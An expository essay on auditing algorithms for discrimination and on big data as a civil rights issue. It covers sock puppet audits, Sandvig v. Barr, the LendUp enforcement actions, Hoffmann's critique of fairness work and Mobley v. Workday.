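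The calculation assumes that what happens to one profile doesn't affect another. If the network detects that all 2,000 profiles come from the same computer, or the advertiser's budget runs out halfway through, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

If the assumption holds, the audit establishes that, for profiles like these and at that time, being listed as a woman lowered the chance of seeing the advertisement. It does not establish who or what was responsible. The employer may have asked for men, the network's software may have learned that men click on such advertisements more often, or women may cost more to reach. According to The Register's *Sorry Dave I cant code that AIs prejudice problem* (2017), young women saw fewer advertisements for science and technology jobs because advertisers valued them more highly, which made them more expensive to reach, and software built to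 save money showed the advertisements to people who cost less.

A researcher can rule out the first explanation by buying the advertisement. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker did this on Facebook, in a study that Bandy reviews. They placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology without any preference for men or women, but it reached fewer women than men. Outside researchers have more trouble separating the effect of price from that of predicted clicks, since networks commonly combine the two in a single auction.

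The 6-point gap also does not measure what happens to real users, whose browsing differs in ways that the identical profiles leave out. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8, exactly the four-fifths threshold, but US agencies wrote that guideline for employers choosing among applicants, and seeing a job advertisement is only an early step toward being hired.

### The lawsuit over false profiles

In 2016 Sandvig and Karahalios, together with two computer scientists and a media organisation, sued the US government, represented by the ACLU. They wanted to test whether job and housing sites discriminated, which meant breaking the sites' terms of service, and they argued that prosecuting them for it would violate the First Amendment. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse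 Act. This meant the planned research was legal under the Act, so the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding the constitutional question.

One trial judge's reading does not bind other courts. In June 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a policeman who had taken money to search a licence plate database. Upturn had joined a brief warning that a broad reading would deter people from testing for discrimination online. The Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose is not a crime under the Act, but expressly left open whether a contract or policy can set the limits of access. Sandvig's lab therefore overstates the decision on its *Projects* page, where it describes the ruling as affirming the right of researchers and journalists to audit algorithms.

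Companies can also obstruct researchers without using the criminal law. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to collect the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its terms and its users' privacy. The 2014 paper had suggested that relying on real people might protect researchers, but it did not protect the NYU team.

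### What auditors have tested since

Bandy found 62 published audits of algorithms in commercial or public use, including one published in 2012 and 22 in 2019. The main subject was distortion of news and other media in 29 audits, discrimination in 21, plain errors in seven, and exploitation of personal information or other people's content in five. Scraping was the most common method, used in 30 studies, followed by crowdsourcing in 16 and sock puppets in 12. Four studies audited code, and three used what Bandy calls carrier puppets, whose actions can affect real users, as Lambrecht and Tucker's advertisement did. Some studies used more than one method. Thirty audits targeted Google and eight targeted Facebook.

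Bandy had searched partly for papers that cited Sandvig and colleagues, so the sample isn't independent evidence of their influence. The researchers in it mostly chose a cheaper method than the one Sandvig's group had recommended.

Several audits found the kinds of discrimination that the collection's contributors had feared. In a sock puppet study that Sandvig and Karahalios co-wrote, profiles set up as white users received more housing advertisements, while those set up as African Americans received more for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Joy Buolamwini tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. One company's product misclassified 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, a difference that would have looked much smaller if she had compared only men with women. In the clearest repair in Bandy's sample, LinkedIn's staff changed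 how its search for recruits ranked people, and the share of searches with results representative by gender rose from 50 to 95 per cent.

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) later reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. It covered only systems that the public can use directly, which excludes police face recognition, for example. The audits still concentrated on a few platforms, the United States and English-language material, and many treated race or gender as binary. A search in six other languages found no further audits. This narrow focus matters because the same algorithm can give different results where it has different material to choose from. The basic method has changed less than the systems being audited. Penn HCI's course slides, *AI Auditing*, still taught the five designs in spring 2026.

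### Harms that an audit can miss

Barocas and Levy, who had both written for the 2014 collection, were among the critics. With Briana Vecchione, they pointed out that an audit examines one moment in a longer process. An analysis of over 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer. Most stopped at the callback, though substantial further discrimination occurred after it. Audits can't easily test for discrimination in jobs that people get through friends. They also record single incidents, whereas discrimination can do harm through small disadvantages that build up over a lifetime.

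Another objection applies particularly to software. Many hiring programs never receive an applicant's race, so a test that changes only the race on a profile will find no discrimination, even if the program marks down Black applicants through proxies. Auditors can instead compare how real applicants from different groups fare, but then the result depends on whose records they use. Vecchione and colleagues criticised an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, because the auditors reported no bias without describing the data they had used.

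People may also use a system differently from how its makers advise. The ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, and Amazon objected that they should have set it to 99 per cent.

### Outside auditing in 2025 and after

Public bodies have begun to accept evidence from outside tests. The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands without targeting men or women, and Facebook's own figures showed that it had displayed an advertisement for a receptionist mostly to women and one for a mechanic mostly to men. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex.

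Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much larger audit of TikTok, which Bandy had listed among the neglected platforms. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 323 experiments with sock puppet accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The researchers had each account watch videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Between 30 April and 11 November 2024 the accounts viewed about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more recommendations from the opposing side. The imbalance appeared in all three states, and differences in likes, views and followers did not explain it. This is good evidence of unequal treatment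 but, as with the engineering job, it only weakly indicates the cause and doesn't show that anyone at TikTok wanted the result.

To investigate causes, researchers need data from inside the companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide some. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform for data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, they can also apply for non-public data through a national regulator. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to the right to non-discrimination, so a study of American job advertisements would not ordinarily qualify. Because the platforms supply the data themselves, sock puppets are still useful for checking it.

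Companies have been slow to comply even with the duty to share public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to this data too burdensome. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including terms of service that forbade eligible researchers from scraping its public pages.

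## Big data as a civil rights matter, and how the collection was received

An audit may show that a website treats women or Black users worse, but people still have to decide whether that is wrong and who should fix it. In 2014, American civil rights groups argued that this was partly their job. Organisations now rely on data systems to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and those systems can reproduce old exclusions even if nobody intends it. People cannot repair harm to a group by managing their own privacy more carefully. So equality law, and the groups that have spent decades pressing for its enforcement, should help govern these systems.

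### How far the collection makes the argument

Few people disputed that data had begun to shape important decisions. In *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, Barocas, Bradley and colleagues listed lending, hiring, college admissions, advertising and policing as areas where this was happening. The Chicago police had a list of about 400 people whom their analysis had identified as most likely to be involved in a violent crime. The collection covers rather different subjects, and Eubanks's list of them leaves out jobs, credit and housing. The difference matters in court because federal law bans discrimination in hiring, lending and housing but places far fewer limits on how a shop chooses its special offers.

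Barocas's essay explains how exclusion can return without intent, which is the best supported part of the argument. In their evidence to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst connected this unintended exclusion to what sociologists call institutional discrimination, which arises from unconscious bias, entrenched routines and the lasting economic effects of earlier discrimination. The mechanisms they describe show that a system can discriminate in this way, but not how often real systems do, and in 2014 few outsiders could find out.

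The claim about privacy departed from earlier approaches. When American agencies and credit bureaus computerised their files in the 1950s and 1960s, critics also feared unfair treatment, and Congress responded with laws such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute their own records. The White House report of May 2014 considered a similar approach, an agreed list of which information companies could collect freely and which required consent. Joseph Turow, one of the collection's contributors, told McKenzie (2014), in *Where the White House "Big Data" Report Falls Short*, that this contradicted the whole idea of big data, because pieces of information that are harmless on their own can be combined to reach a serious conclusion about someone. The essay by boyd, Levy and Marwick goes further, because people cannot withhold their friends' records.

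People also don't always use their individual rights. Leurs and Shepherd (2016), in *Datafication & Discrimination*, examined Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants, which handled about 750,000 transactions in 2014. People on file have a legal right to see their data, but they made 26 requests that year, down from 111 in 2012. Leurs and Shepherd blamed poor information about the right, though some people may also have been afraid to ask.

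The contributors agreed least on what should follow. Sandvig's group wanted changes to computer crime law and money for testing, Eubanks wrote about human rights, and boyd, Levy and Marwick doubted that a list of protected groups was enough. The explicit call for civil rights organisations to take part appeared in related documents, such as the principles OTI signed in February. The plainest version was in the foreword to Robinson and Yu's report, which described the same issue as a matter of big data or of criminal justice reform, as the reader preferred.

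The call does not follow from the other claims alone, since consumer protection or data protection law might address the harms instead. One advantage of equality law is that disparate impact doctrine already covers unintended harm to groups. Gangadharan was interested in that doctrine but doubted that anyone would apply it. She told McKenzie that discrimination could no longer be left out of the conversation about big data, then asked what it would take for the government to do a "nitty gritty disparate impact analysis".

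### The newspaper debate and LendUp

Gangadharan took her case to a wider readership on 6 August 2014 in the New York Times' *Is Big Data Spreading Inequality?* (2014), a set of short opinion pieces. In a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted under the same title, she wrote that commercial profiling "could turn de facto discrimination into a high-tech enterprise". Jake Rosenberg of LendUp, an online lender, answered that companies like his did the opposite by creating new data on how people with thin credit histories handled credit, so that lenders could serve them.

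The problem Rosenberg described was real. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2014) put the number of Americans with too little credit history for a score at about 64 million. At the FTC workshop that September, a speaker cited a study by the data company LexisNexis. Traditional methods could not score 41 per cent of Black and Hispanic people in the study, compared with 24 per cent of the general population. The company's new method could score 81 per cent of those left out. If it worked equally well for every group, about 8 per cent of Black and Hispanic people and 5 per cent of the general population would remain unscored.

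LexisNexis was selling the method, so it had an interest in these figures. Lenders can also use a new score to refuse someone a loan or to charge more, and the NCLC thought it was unclear whether such products would benefit low-income borrowers.

LendUp, Rosenberg's own company, was a poor example for the argument. In 2016 the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, found that LendUp had marketed its loans since 2012 as a way to build a credit record, but had reported none of them to the credit reporting companies until at least February 2014, so customers who repaid on time before then gained no credit record. LendUp also promised that reliable borrowers would climb a "LendUp Ladder" to cheaper loans. It advertised these loans nationwide, but for most of its existence it did not offer them outside California. The regulator ordered LendUp to refund about $1.83 million to more than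 50,000 customers and to pay a $1.8 million penalty.

In September 2021 the CFPB sued LendUp again, alleging that tens of thousands of borrowers had climbed the ladder without getting better terms, and that the company had sent over 71,800 refusal notices that did not accurately state the main reasons. According to the CFPB, LendUp agreed to stop making loans and a court entered the settlement on 30 December, so the allegations never went to trial.

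None of this refutes Rosenberg's general point. The regulator did not find that LendUp's scoring disadvantaged any racial group, and one company's broken promises can't show whether new data helps borrowers. The allegation about refusal notices is closest to Gangadharan's concern. If applicants get the wrong reason for a refusal, they can't contest the decision, and they are unlikely to notice that people like them keep getting refused.

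Christopher Wolf, who co-chaired a privacy think tank and was the Anti-Defamation League's national civil rights chairman, took a more favorable view of data in *The Commercial Use of Big Data Can Help Improve Equality* (2014). He cited researchers who had used land records to reveal unequal city services in Moore County, North Carolina. He also cited school figures showing that one in five African-American students had been suspended, compared with one in twenty white students. New York was collecting data on the health of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people because so little existed.

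These examples use data to describe how groups fare, whereas Gangadharan objected to companies using data to make decisions about individuals. The two positions are compatible, and the civil rights groups' principles had included both. Wolf's remaining example does involve such decisions. Entelo, a recruitment company, searched social media and other public data for job candidates from underrepresented groups. To do that, it had to infer who belonged to those groups, and a prejudiced employer could use the same inference to exclude those candidates.

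### Hoffmann's critique

Rosenberg and Wolf thought the civil rights case overstated the dangers. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argued that the goals of antidiscrimination thinking are too modest, and that work on data had inherited three of its weaknesses.

One problem Hoffmann identifies is a fixation on bad actors. Hoffmann draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that American courts treated discrimination as the fault of individuals, and so required victims to trace their harm to a particular culprit. Researchers on algorithms often say that nobody intended the harm, but in Hoffmann's view many of them have only replaced the bad actor with "bad data" or a "bad algorithm". A company can then repair its dataset without changing anything around it.

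Examining one category at a time can also hide discrimination. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when they complained about race and with white women when they complained about sex. An audit can miss discrimination in the same way. Suppose an employer hires half of its 150 Black male applicants, half of its 150 white women and half of its 250 white men, but only 10 of its 50 Black women. It has hired 42.5 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths guideline. The rates for women and men are also 42.5 and 50 per cent, so that comparison passes too. But the employer has hired only 20 per cent of Black women, compared with 50 per cent of all other applicants.

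Computer scientists have proposed checking every combination of traits, which would catch this employer. Hoffmann considers that an improvement but not what Crenshaw meant, because it takes the categories as given and ignores how institutions create them and rank people by them. Looking only for disadvantage also leaves the advantages of other groups unexamined. Even equal error rates can have unequal effects. If a system wrongly flags rich and poor people equally often, the rich will find it easier to contest the mistake.

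The last weakness is a narrow focus on rights, opportunities and money. Safiya Noble found that Google searches for "black girls" returned explicit and degrading results. Nobody lost a job or a loan as a result, and compensation would not undo the insult.

Hoffmann does not present the collection as an example of these faults. The article cites Gangadharan's introduction once, in a "see also" after a passage on the White House reports, when describing how data and discrimination became a recognised subject of study. But it lists a criminal justice primer that Gangadharan co-wrote for the October 2014 conference among works that consider only the usual goods.

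Hoffmann's critique fits some of the essays better than others. It applies well to Barocas's essay, whose mechanisms are separate faults that an engineer might be asked to fix. It applies less to Gangadharan, whose definition of discrimination was already much wider than the law's, and to boyd, Levy and Marwick, who were writing about people whom no protected category describes. Civil rights lawyers also have a practical reason to look for a particular fault, since a court needs a defendant and a practice it can order the defendant to change. Hoffmann, who says the limits are not fatal, proposes directions for research but no rule that a court or agency could apply.

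### The editors' later work

Gangadharan moved to the London School of Economics, where she co-leads Our Data Bodies, a project on how data collection affects marginalised communities in the United States, and another project on technology and European civil society (Data & Society lists both). She and Jędrzej Niklas interviewed 30 people from 28 organisations for *Between Antidiscrimination and Data* (Peña Gangadharan and Niklas, 2018), to investigate whether European human rights groups were ready for their role in the civil rights argument.

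The groups were mostly not ready to address data-driven discrimination. Privacy and digital rights groups generally didn't treat discrimination as a priority, and many of the other groups knew little about automated systems. When asked about it, many interviewees thought of databases that misclassified minorities, or of "equality data", which campaigners collect about a disadvantaged group to support its claims to equal rights.

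Equality data can set anti-discrimination groups and privacy groups against each other. A Roma rights group might want schools to record ethnicity to prove that they segregate Roma children, while a privacy group might consider the same records dangerous. Privacy groups have historical reasons to worry. A French royal decree of 1724 ordered a register of beggars, and in 1907 the colonial authorities in South Africa began fingerprinting Indian males over the age of eight to limit immigration. Peña Gangadharan and Niklas expected such conflicts and recommended that funders help each side learn the other's subject. Their thirty interviews cannot represent all of Europe, but they suggest that rights groups may not take up the issue unprompted.

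Peña Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, compared research on data justice with the influential field of fairness, accountability and transparency, which concentrates on engineering choices. They wanted debate to start from marginalisation and treat technology as one part of it. This is close to Hoffmann's position, and the two articles appeared in the same journal in the same month. The article also distanced Peña Gangadharan somewhat from Barocas, a fellow editor of the collection, who had helped to found the fairness field by organising its early workshops.

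Eubanks returned to the subject in *Automating Inequality* (2018), which examines three American systems that affect poor people. Indiana hired a group led by IBM to automate welfare applications, and the state turned down more than a million applications in three years, 54 per cent more than in the previous three. Part of the increase may reflect more people applying, since the figure is a count rather than a rate and a recession began in December 2007. Many denial letters gave the reason as "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missed telephone call or an unsigned form. In Los Angeles, Eubanks studied a system that ranks homeless people for scarce housing.

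The third system, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores reports of suspected child neglect or abuse from 1 to 20. It draws heavily on public service records, which include a family's use of a county clinic but not therapy it pays for privately. Eubanks found that poor people were recorded in far more detail than their richer neighbours, whereas Lerman had worried about poor people missing from the data.

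### Reviews and citations

The press and reviewers seem to have ignored the collection in 2014 and 2015. The Nation's *Is ‘Big Data’ Actually Reinforcing Social Inequalities?* covered Robinson and Yu's report instead, and Grimmelmann reviewed the draft by Barocas and Selbst. The evidence of the collection's reception is mainly citations, several of them brief. Leurs and Shepherd refer readers to it for an overview of the inequalities that big data perpetuates, then describe a case of their own. In 2001 Leurs worked for a Dutch mobile phone company whose risk program kept rejecting young men of foreign descent with clean credit records. A manager confirmed that the program targeted certain groups, "especially those Somalis".

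Other scholars cite single essays. A Data & Society bibliography lists the one by boyd, Levy and Marwick, and university courses assign the one on audits. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe and colleagues, cites the collection, but Barocas and Levy contributed to both, so the citation is weak evidence of a wider readership.

In May 2016 the White House published a second report, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*, which warned that algorithmic systems could unintentionally perpetuate historical biases. The contributors had been making this point for two years, but so had the civil rights groups, Robinson and Yu, and the White House itself in its earlier report. The similarity is therefore not evidence that the collection influenced the second report.

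### Civil rights enforcement since 2025

OTI continued to treat data as a civil rights issue. In 2020 it published *Automated Intrusion, Systemic Discrimination* by Christine Bannan and colleagues. MMTC (2020), an American group that promotes diversity in media and telecoms, cited it in a paper on artificial intelligence. In 2023 OTI sent the federal telecommunications agency comments on privacy, equity and civil rights. Its attention has since shifted towards the government's own use of data. It has written about how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, obtained access to Social Security records, and about surveillance that could support mass deportations.

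Federal policy has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine the civil rights argument relies on most. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, on the ground that it pushes employers to consider race, which is a strong form of the anticlassification view. The EEOC began closing its pending disparate impact cases that September, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

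Rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they must find the lawyers and the evidence themselves. Some states have instead added protections. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

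The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had handed it the job of screening applicants. The EEOC, under the previous administration, had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

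Barocas and Selbst had seen a difficulty in suing employers over software that the employers had bought and could not fix. The ruling may ease that difficulty, because Workday can change its own product.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged forty and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Lin found that these applicants had enough in common to pursue the claim together, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated against them. Workday denies that it did and says its customers make the hiring decisions.
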